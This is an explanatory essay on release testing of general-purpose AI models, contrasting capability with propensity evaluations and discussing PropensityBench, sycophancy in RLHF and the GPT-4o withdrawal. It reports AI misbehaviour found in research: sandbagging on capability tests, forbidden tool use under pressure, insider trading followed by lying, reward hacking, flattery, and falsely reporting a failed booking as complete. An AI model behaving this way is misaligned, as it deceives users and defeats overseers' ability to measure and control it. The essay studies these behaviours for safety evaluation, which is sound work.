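# Foreseeable Propensity and Demonstrated Capability as Release Tests for General-Purpose AI Models

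## What it means to foresee a model's behaviour

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies build such models into many products, including chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers test a new model before they release it, and a bad result can lead them to delay, restrict or cancel the release. Many of the tests look for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. But a model can also do harm in ordinary conversation, when nobody is trying to misuse it, by manipulating people or making them dependent on it. It is uncertain how far developers can foresee this kind of harm, and whether an expectation of bad behaviour should stop a release in the way that proof of a dangerous ability can.

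A tester tells a model to write a deceptive message to talk a stranger into sending money, and it writes a convincing one. A lonely man chats with the same model every evening, and nobody has told it to persuade him of anything. It may answer him honestly, or it may play on his guilt whenever he says he has to go. The tester's result shows that the model can manipulate, but not whether it will manipulate him.

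Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured something close to this contrast in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They had people discuss public policy with Gemini 3 Pro, which they had given the hidden goal of winning the person over to one side. When they also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive. Neither figure applies to the lonely man's case, since the model had a hidden goal both times, but the gap shows how much a model's use of manipulation depends on what someone has asked it to do.

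### Capability, propensity, affordance and effect

A model's capability is the most it can do when testers work to bring it out through prompting, tools or further training, a process called elicitation. Its propensity is what it tends to do in a given range of situations when it could do otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the distinction as what a system can do and what it tends to do.

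The longer wording is still worth keeping, because "when it could do otherwise" separates a tendency from an inability. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, illustrates this with truthfulness. A model gives true answers if it knows the facts and reports them honestly, so its score on a truthfulness test can rise because it has learned more facts, with no change in its honesty.

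The words "in a given range of situations" also matter because a propensity depends on the situation. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares capabilities and propensities to the fragility of a wine glass. A fragile glass would break if something struck it, and it is fragile even if nothing ever does. On this account, a capability shows in how behaviour changes as tasks get harder, while a propensity shows in how behaviour changes with incentives, such as whether the user seems vulnerable, whether a refusal would disappoint, or whether there are signs that someone is watching. Calling a model "manipulative" is therefore incomplete without naming the situations in which it manipulates.

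Propensities also help predict how well a model will do at a task. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) built a formal model for measuring them, and found that capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone. They imagine a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. It makes worse assignments than it could, and a test of its planning ability might never reveal why.

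An affordance is something a model can draw on in use, such as tools, memory, a voice or a large audience. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives the example of internet access, which lets a model do more, including more harm, and so calls for different and probably stricter tests. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* describes a causal chain that runs from a model's capabilities and propensities, through the affordances available in a particular setting, to the system's behaviour and then its effects on the world.

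Those effects need measuring separately, because a count of bad replies does not by itself measure harm. In the public-policy chats, Akbulut and colleagues found that talking to the model changed people's beliefs more than reading one-sided information cards did. But people who talked to the openly manipulative version did not change their minds significantly more often than people who talked to the other version, even though the manipulative version used manipulative techniques more than three times as often.

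### Where the distinction came from

The distinction entered AI safety in May 2023 with *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper proposed two kinds of test. "Dangerous capability" evaluations would establish whether a model could cause extreme harm, and would look for nine capabilities, including cyberattack, deception and manipulation. "Alignment" evaluations would establish whether the model had the propensity to use its capabilities harmfully.

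Capability testing started earlier than alignment testing, and by then the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to spread and sustain themselves without human help. Shevlane and colleagues expected thorough alignment tests to be the hardest to build, because a developer needs assurance that a model will behave well across a very wide range of settings, including ones that nobody can stage. A model's statement that it has no objection to being shut down is little evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, dangerous-capability tests became central to work on catastrophic risk. In 2023 Anthropic set out criteria for unacceptable risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

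Researchers began to write "propensity evaluation" instead of "alignment evaluation", partly because "alignment" also refers to the much larger question of whether a system's goals match human ones. Romero and colleagues still recommend "propensity" as the less loaded word, and their tests cover 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for meeting the duties in the EU's AI Act, also lists propensities, separately from capabilities and affordances, as possible sources of large-scale risk.

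### How developers make and release a general model

Developers make a general model in two stages. In pre-training, they run a very large amount of text through it and adjust its internal numbers until it can predict well how a passage continues. The model picks up most of its knowledge in this stage, and it learns to respond like an assistant in the second, post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, describes how the company does post-training. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then the model produces its own responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether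 users like it.

A model's tendency to flatter or to be blunt comes from the mix of training signals and the weight each one carries, rather than being programmed in directly. The tendency can therefore surprise the developer, but the developer already has the mix as evidence before running any test. Post-training increasingly raises ability as well, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international expert report of that name. One round of training may therefore change both what a model can do and what it tends to do.

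A finished candidate then goes through checks. In 2025 OpenAI ran its candidates on fixed sets of test questions, had experienced staff spend time talking to them, and carried out safety tests, which for the most advanced models covered cyberattacks and biological weapons. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, before releasing it to everyone.

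Developers also keep changing a model after launch. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in about a year. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended a gradual release, in which a developer widens a model's exposure as evidence of its safety builds up, and tests it again after further training or the addition of new tools. Any claim about what a developer could have foreseen should therefore specify a date, because the answer may differ between the day it chose the reward signals, the day the test results came in and the end of the first week with real users.

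A release trigger is a finding that, under a stated rule, blocks, delays or restricts a model's release, so the rule matters as much as the finding. In early 2025, the tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods), but used those results more to track its progress than to delay a launch. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, it committed to treating such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Another type of rule sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a framework or law requires safeguards or forbids release.

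### Kind, tendency and rate

People use "foresee" for achievements that differ a good deal in difficulty. A developer may foresee the kind of behaviour, meaning that models of this sort may behave so. It may foresee the tendency, meaning that this model will. Or it may foresee the rate: how often the model will do it, and with what harm. (Courts attach legal meanings of their own to "foreseeable".)

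Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had foreseen the kind of fault it might have but had not measured whether this version had it. The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process contained no test for it.

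The Google DeepMind experiment is evidence about tendency. It shows that a particular model, given a goal and some freedom in how to pursue it, will appeal to fear and guilt in some of its replies. The 8.8% rate depends on the conditions the experimenters created. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the model used manipulative techniques more often.

To forecast the rate, a developer must estimate what will happen in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) attempted this at OpenAI by using a new model to replay past conversations and counting the misbehaviour in its replies. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from actual use. Their worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model uses a trick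 that scores well in training without doing what the developer wanted. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

Both rates are small, but they can produce many cases across a large user base. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them received one reply a week, the predicted rate would mean 8,500 cases and the actual rate 176,000. This is only an illustration, because the user count is older than the model and the researchers measured only part of its traffic. They also counted replies, not injuries, so even a perfect forecast of this type would not show how much harm followed.

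These differences affect what one can fairly ask of a developer. A warning in a risk document is easy to write and very hard to prove wrong, and it usually applies to every model on the market. It is therefore a poor reason to stop any one model, but a decent reason to require a test and monitoring for the behaviour after release. A failed test is evidence about a particular model. The developer can retrain the model, restrict it, or explain why the test situation won't come up in practice, but can no longer claim not to have known about the behaviour. One can ask still more of a developer with a numerical forecast, because outsiders can compare it with the previous model's record, with a limit fixed in advance, and later with what happened. The calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of about 21, which people know only because the team had committed to a number.

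The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* roughly follows this progression. Companies that sign it must identify risks, partly from sources not specific to any model, such as past incidents and published research. They must then test the model itself, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. They must complete this process at least once before placing the model on the market.

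### Two positions on what may stop a release

On one view, only a demonstrated capability is strong enough evidence to stop a release. Shevlane and colleagues did not go that far, but they supplied much of the argument for it. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is misaligned. A developer who follows this rule can flag a model as dangerous without predicting how it will behave. The developer uses evidence about propensity afterwards, as part of the case for releasing a very capable model.

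Demonstrated capability also has a logical advantage as a test, because one well-documented success proves that a model can do something. A claim about what a model tends to do depends on which situations the testers chose. Voudouris and colleagues object that hostile prompting samples only a tiny, deliberately extreme part of the range. Such prompting cannot distinguish what a model does under contrived provocation from what it would do reliably. But failing to bring out an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could greatly improve its performance. Voudouris and colleagues also do not think that an average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, properly measures a capability.

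The opposing view starts from harms that need no exceptional ability. A model far less capable than the best can flatter users or make them feel guilty for leaving. Over months, this may produce emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on a chatbot that harms their other relationships or their wellbeing. No capability threshold handles such cases well, because one low enough to catch the harm would also catch every chatbot.

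Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, similarly argues that a model without frontier capabilities can still pose a risk. He proposes a "dual trigger" that combines high general capability with a demonstrated propensity for specific harms. He is considering which models the EU should place under stricter oversight, a milder step than blocking a release. He would still screen models for capability first, and let weaker models through unless they showed warning signs of manipulation or loss of control, or were meant for high-risk uses.

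The two views are closer than they first appear because of the word "demonstrated". Vanschoren wants test results about the particular model, so a general warning that chatbots may foster dependence would not satisfy him either. He also concedes that the available safety tests are immature and cover only some of the risks. Much of the remaining disagreement is about measurement, specifically whether a test of a model's propensities can ever be as hard to dispute as a demonstration of its capabilities.

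## Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

A demonstrated capability is hard to dispute, but a developer hoping to release a model usually has to show that the model cannot do something dangerous. The developer then needs both a test that the model fails and an argument for why failing it shows that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

### From a failed test to a claim of safety

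Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Theirs begins with a harm to rule out, which is a model helping someone without technical skills to find and exploit weaknesses in the computers of critical national infrastructure. They advise developers to test at least the easiest routes to harm, because a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage the harder ones.

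Testers cannot have a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises on which performance should track the real skill. For cyberattacks, these are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model searches a target system for a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark the result by checking whether the model found the string.

The testers also need a pass mark, which they ideally set by having people of known skill attempt the same tasks. In the worked example, the pass mark is the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the non-expert still does worse than an apprentice when working with the model, the model has not made him a more serious attacker.

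In the next step, elicitation, the testers rewrite their prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, add software that lets it work through a task in many steps, and fine-tune it (train it further on examples such as correct solutions). They stop when the avoidable failures are gone and more effort brings little improvement. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on its members' practices, some developers also keep "low-refusal" versions of a model for testing. A model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge, and an outsider might extract it with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training) or some basic fine-tuning.

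If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks in the best set-up tested, that result is a lower bound on its ability, because a more skilful team might get it to solve 55. To argue that the model cannot cause the harm, the developer needs an upper bound, which no test provides directly.

*Safety Cases* (2024) lists what else must be true for failure on the test tasks to show that a model is incapable. The testers must have found the strategies that a user or the model might pursue, and must be about as good at finding strategies as the user or the model. Failure on the proxy tasks must imply failure at the real task. Fine-tuning must reliably bring out whatever ability the model has, and the model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it. The testers observe only that the model fails the tasks after fine-tuning. The other premises need separate evidence and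 a good deal of expert judgement.

Each premise can fail. Goemans and colleagues point out that commercial pressure may lead a developer to pick tasks its model does badly on, and that a hostile state may have better training examples than the testers. Outsiders also keep finding ways to improve a model after its release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends leaving a safety margin, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

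A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CeSIA's *Dangerous Propensity Evaluations* describes experiments in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, without being given a goal, did worse on capability tests when a low score seemed likely to help them remain helpful in the long run. Goemans and colleagues had thought in 2024 that the models of the day were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Because a model might sandbag, an argument from inability depends on the claim that the model was trying, which is a claim about propensity. Fine-tuning on correct solutions gives some assurance, because it trains the model to produce the answers it might be holding back, though this works less well if the example solutions are poor.

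Despite these gaps, the argument that a model is incapable of harm is attractive because, if a model cannot help with an attack, it does not matter who is using it or how it tends to behave. The argument works only while models are weak enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, and that this argument would fail once models crossed dangerous capability thresholds. A developer must then argue that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model could cause it but reliably won't.

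Claims about what a model can do are easy to confuse with claims about what it tends to do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups trained refusals with the claim that a model could not cause serious harm however anyone modified it. But a refusal is a tendency, and the ability may remain when the refusal is gone, which is why testers build low-refusal models.

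### Why a tendency has no maximum

To test a propensity, testers put the model in a situation where it could take any of several actions and record which one it takes. They then repeat the test with different surface details but the same underlying choice. CeSIA recommends looking for consistency across such variations rather than for the model's most extreme behaviour. The result is the proportion of the testers' chosen situations in which the model misbehaved.

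Better prompts make a capability test more accurate because they reveal more of what the model can do. Pushing harder does not do the same for a propensity test, because a prompt that leads the model towards manipulation changes the behaviour that the testers wanted to measure. If they try a thousand prompts and report the worst reply, they have shown that the model can manipulate, which is a capability result.

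The measured rate of a behavior can depend heavily on which situations a test includes. Suppose a chatbot makes users feel guilty for leaving in 2% of ordinary goodbyes, but in 30% of goodbyes from people who sound lonely. If nine in ten test conversations are ordinary, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. If half are ordinary, the same chatbot's rate is 16%. Both figures are correct, but neither is a good guide for an app whose users are mostly lonely people. The developer of that app should expect a rate close to 30%.

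Experiments find large effects of this kind. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports on twelve models that acted as purchasing assistants for companies and had to follow environmental rules. The models often broke the rules when doing so saved money or when they were under social pressure. Stating the penalty for a violation could backfire, because it turned a legal duty into a cost that the model could weigh against the savings. CeSIA describes an earlier test by Apollo Research in which GPT-4 traded on inside information and then lied about it. The model deceived more often when it could reason in writing before acting. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) uses a decision-making task, adapted from one designed for people, to study how an agent's surroundings shape its choices.

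The size of the test matters too. As *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) explains, a test can miss a behaviour even if its questions come from the same mix as real use, because real use involves far more questions. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 replies, a test of 1,000 replies will miss the behaviour about nine times in ten, but a million real replies would contain about a hundred cases.

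### A curve for ability and a band for tendency

A pupil's exam mark similarly depends on both the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the exam. Item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, separates the two by giving each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues extended the theory to propensities in February 2026.

They start from a standard model of ability:

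P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The number a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability along an S-shaped curve. With a = 1, a model succeeds 50% of the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. The probability of success never falls as ability rises.

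A propensity can cause harm by being too strong or too weak. A financial adviser with too little appetite for risk turns down good investments, and one with too much accepts bad ones. How strong a propensity must be to cause a mistake depends on the question. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a model that prefers red and must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

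They therefore give each question an ideal band, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and multiply two S-shaped curves:

P = σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the model's propensity. The factor containing l shrinks when the model has too little of the trait, and the factor containing u shrinks when it has too much. If u goes to infinity, no amount of the trait is too much, and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

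The plain product has a flaw. For a band from −1 to 1 with a = 1, a model in the exact middle, with θ = 0, gets only σ(1) × σ(1), or 0.53, although it has the ideal amount of the trait. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues correct this by making the curves steeper for narrow bands and rescaling the result so that its peak is always 1:

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

where r is half the width of the band and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1.

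In the example, r is 1, so a′ is e (about 2.72) and the divisor is σ(2.72)², or 0.88. At θ = 0, both curves equal 0.938, and their product divided by 0.88 is 1.00. At the upper limit, θ = 1, the curves are 0.996 and 0.5, so the result is 0.57. At θ = 2, they are almost 1 and 0.062, so the result is 0.07. The table lists these values beside those of an ability curve with a difficulty of −1.

| θ | Ability curve (b = −1, a = 1) | Band from −1 to 1 (a = 1) |
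|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

Ideally, the probability at the edge of a band would be exactly 0.5, to match the ability model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that it lies between 0.5 and about 0.566 when a = 1, and this example is the worst case.

To measure a model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give it many questions whose bands they already know, and find the value of θ that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. In principle, the mix of questions then matters much less, because the bands already account for how much of the trait each question allows. But the method gives each model only one value of θ per trait, which will hide any change in the model's tendency between situations, for example when it is talking to a lonely person. They accept that a model may need two values.

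"Success" also means choosing the best option for the task, which may not be harmless. To use the method on manipulation, someone would have to decide how much persuasion is right in each situation, and people will disagree about that far more than about which pot holds more money.

### What the measurements could predict

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on twelve models: ten from six families of open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They used 1,412 three-option questions to measure four traits: a preference for red over blue, aversion to risk, introversion, and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that a wrong answer would indicate a leaning rather than a lack of ability. Another model, GPT-4.1, assigned each question to a band using a written scale.

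They then instructed the models to lean one way or the other, at seven levels. For risk, the instructions ranged from an "absolute and unconditional" preference for certainty, through neutrality, to an equally extreme preference for the biggest possible gain. For most combinations of model and trait, the measured value had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level. This is a necessary check that the measurement changes when a model is made to lean differently.

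The models did worst on introversion, where only four of the twelve reached 0.9. When the researchers gave Nvidia's Nemotron the strongest instruction to prefer isolation, it scored 2.74 on a scale where 3 is extremely sociable. It is unclear whether the model didn't follow the instruction or the questions didn't measure the trait. The models also differed when they had no instruction. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, scored −2.79 for risk, close to the most reckless score possible.

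In a harder test, the researchers checked whether knowledge about propensities helps to predict behaviour on other tasks. They used 360 questions. Half had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model inclined to overreach would get those wrong. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict which questions the model would get right. One version of the classifier used 18 ratings of the abilities that a question demands, and other versions also used the question's propensity bands.

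They scored the predictions by how often the classifier ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For models with no induced leaning, the average rose from 0.673 to 0.689 with the band for overreaching, and to 0.693 with all four bands. The researchers then tried six existing benchmarks that were not designed around a propensity. The bands added only 0.0015 when the classifier had been trained on questions from the same benchmark, but 0.019 when it had not, and in that second case predictions improved for ten of the twelve models.

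The gain on unfamiliar material is small but encouraging, because a release puts a model into situations that its developer has not tested. Even with both kinds of information, the classifiers' predictions on the 360 questions were much closer to guessing than to certainty. A model has few ways to express a propensity in multiple-choice answers, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, which they did not test. None of their four traits is manipulation or a tendency to foster dependence. The paper offers a way to build a measure of such traits, but it does not predict how a chatbot will affect lonely users.

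### Giving a model the dangerous tool

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) tests models in conditions closer to real work. It gives a model a job and a set of simulated tools, including one that would do something dangerous. Researchers can then observe whether the model would use an ability that it doesn't itself have. The test suite covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and "self-proliferation", which includes attempts by a model to copy itself or gain resources.

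Each scenario gives the model two tools for the job, one safe and one dangerous. The model is told that both would achieve the same result, that the dangerous tool is forbidden, and what damage it would cause. The safe tool then fails every time, and the error message indicates a fault elsewhere in the system. The model can keep trying the safe tool, give up, or break the rule and use the dangerous one.

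If the model does not break the rule in the opening round, up to twelve messages follow, each adding pressure. Depending on the scenario, they warn of a deadline or lost revenue, threaten to replace the model, or hint that nobody is checking. The messages also come from increasingly senior sources, from automated systems up to company executives. A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point, so a lower score is better.

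The researchers tested twelve models on 979 scenarios with six types of pressure. They repeated the test with harmless-sounding names for the dangerous tools. In one case, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode", while the warning and the tool's function stayed the same.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
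| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Much newer models have replaced these, so the rates are out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe, but under pressure one breaks the rule more than six times as often as the other. A developer who tested them only without pressure would have missed this difference. When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the failures.

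It is less certain how much of the rise comes from pressure, because the first column covers one round and the second covers thirteen, giving the models more chances to fail. GPT-4o broke the rule in 4.7% of scenarios in the opening round. With the same risk in each of thirteen rounds, it would have reached 1 − 0.953¹³, or 46.5%, almost exactly its measured score. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives about 39%, half its measured score, so repetition alone does not explain its result. The calculation is rough because some scenarios are more likely to produce violations than others. Sehwag and colleagues also found that more than 90% of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a pressure message. A comparison group that received twelve neutral reminders would help separate the effects of pressure and repetition.

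The results bear on the claim that a model without a dangerous capability is safe. The models could not have taken these actions unaided, so a developer could truthfully have reported that they lacked the ability. But many of them used that ability once a tool supplied it. General ability was a poor guide to restraint, since the correlation between a model's score and its place on a popular leaderboard was only about 0.10.

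This does not refute the argument from inability, but it shows that the argument depends heavily on the model staying incapable while in use. A test of the model alone supports only the narrower claim that it cannot do the harm without better tools. Developers can defend a broader claim by testing with the strongest tools that anyone is likely to connect, and by testing again when new ones appear. Where they cannot foresee the tools, they also need evidence about the model's propensity. The argument does not apply to flattery or emotional pressure, because an ordinary chatbot is already capable of both.

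### Whether simulated choices predict real ones

The obvious objection to PropensityBench is that its scenarios were artificial. The tools did nothing, and the safe method failed every time while the bosses grew more insistent, which would be unusual in a real workplace. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that simulated tools are less realistic than real ones in an isolated computer system.

Economists have long faced a similar difficulty when they use surveys to ask what people would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner lake. Where possible, they compare the answers with real payments. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) considers which of their methods carry over to language models. Checks that depend on a respondent having something at stake have no direct equivalent, but consistency checks carry over well. One such check is whether survey respondents value a large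 good at least as highly as a smaller one that it contains.

PropensityBench includes a check of this sort. Renaming a tool should make no difference if its function and the warning stay the same, but it raised the average rate from 46.9% to 64.2%. That is worrying behavior by the models, and it is also a reason not to expect either rate in a real company, where the tools will have different names.

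But the lack of real stakes may matter less for a model than for a person. Someone filling in a survey knows that no money will change hands. A model receives text and produces text or commands whether the situation is real or simulated, and if nothing in the text reveals the simulation, the model has no basis for acting differently. The objection then depends on whether the model can detect that it is being tested, and whether the test situations resemble real use. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations instead of relying on invented ones partly because of doubts on both points.

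Researchers have tried to make invented scenarios more believable. Sehwag and colleagues had 54 reviewers in 13 countries check their scenarios for realism and coherence, and removed those flagged as incoherent. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a set of behavioural tests on 24 models, people rated 100 scenarios partly on how likely they were to come up in real use. Researchers can use such ratings to remove absurd scenarios, but not to establish how often the plausible ones occur, and without that information they cannot convert a test result into a rate for real use.

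Misbehaviour does sometimes reach beyond a simulation. Scientific American reported on a 2026 test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake online identities and tried to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. But one incident doesn't show how often a model misbehaves. The direct way to validate a rate measured in simulation is to compare it with the same model's behaviour after release. That is hardly possible for the tools in PropensityBench, because no responsible developer would give them to a model to find out. By contrast, flattery and guilt-tripping occur in ordinary conversations, so a developer can count them and compare the result with the rate it predicted from its tests.

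## Warning signs in training: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before a developer tests a new model, it already knows what the training rewarded and how earlier models behaved, and both are evidence of how the new model will behave. Sycophancy is a good case for judging how useful that evidence is. Researchers had studied its causes for years before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days.

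### How training on approval favours agreement

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks what it thinks. The chatbot could agree with him or correct him. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people are shown pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer from each pair. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model (also called a preference model), which scores any reply by how much people would like it. These scores serve as a reward signal in post-training.

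Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this does to the amount of agreement. Reward models usually assume that people prefer a reply with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the S-shaped function from the ability curve. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each reply y then changes as follows:

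P_new(y) = P_old(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time before this training, and people prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one in 55% of comparisons. If all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies another, the gap between the scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20β), so the model agrees 34% of the time with β = 1, 54% with β = 5, and 76% with β = 10. A slight preference among raters can therefore greatly increase how often the model agrees. But a model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would still agree less than 3% of the time with β = 5, because it produces few agreeing replies for the training to reinforce.

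Real scores vary from reply to reply, so whether most raters favour agreement does not by itself determine the direction of the change. A few comparisons in which people overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer agreement.

Before training a chatbot, a developer can check whether the reward scores will push it towards agreeing with users or correcting them. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then simulated stronger training by having a model write several replies and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement rose on the prompts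 where the scores had favoured it and fell on the others. The scores therefore predicted whether agreement would rise or fall, but not how much it would change in a real training run.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when people rate replies to their own messages, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the reply that agrees with it. They did not test this, but it is directly relevant to chatbots, where a thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the message rather than from a paid rater who may be judging a stranger's conversation.

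### Experiments before the update

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that sycophancy was common in products people were already using. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it. They also dropped correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", gave wrong answers more often when the user hinted at them, and repeated the user's mistakes about who wrote a famous poem. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, and a hint at a wrong answer cut the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 by up to 27%.

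The team then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those labels. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature raised or lowered a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

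Anthropic's preference model for Claude 2 sometimes scored sycophantic replies above truthful ones. Researchers tested it on 266 common misconceptions, with replies that either endorsed or corrected them. It scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the most appealing of 4,096 attempts, while the correction included no explanation. When the correction did include one, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

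Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning trained it against that preference model. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the repetition of mistakes decreased. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. A developer reading this paper in 2023 would have learned that training for approval could produce sycophancy, but not that it always would.

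Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used a method closer to what OpenAI later did. They trained a small Llama model, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They tested it in therapy-like conversations, trip booking, advice on risky actions, and political questions. In all four, the model learned harmful ways of earning approval, often within a few rounds of training. For example, when the booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through.

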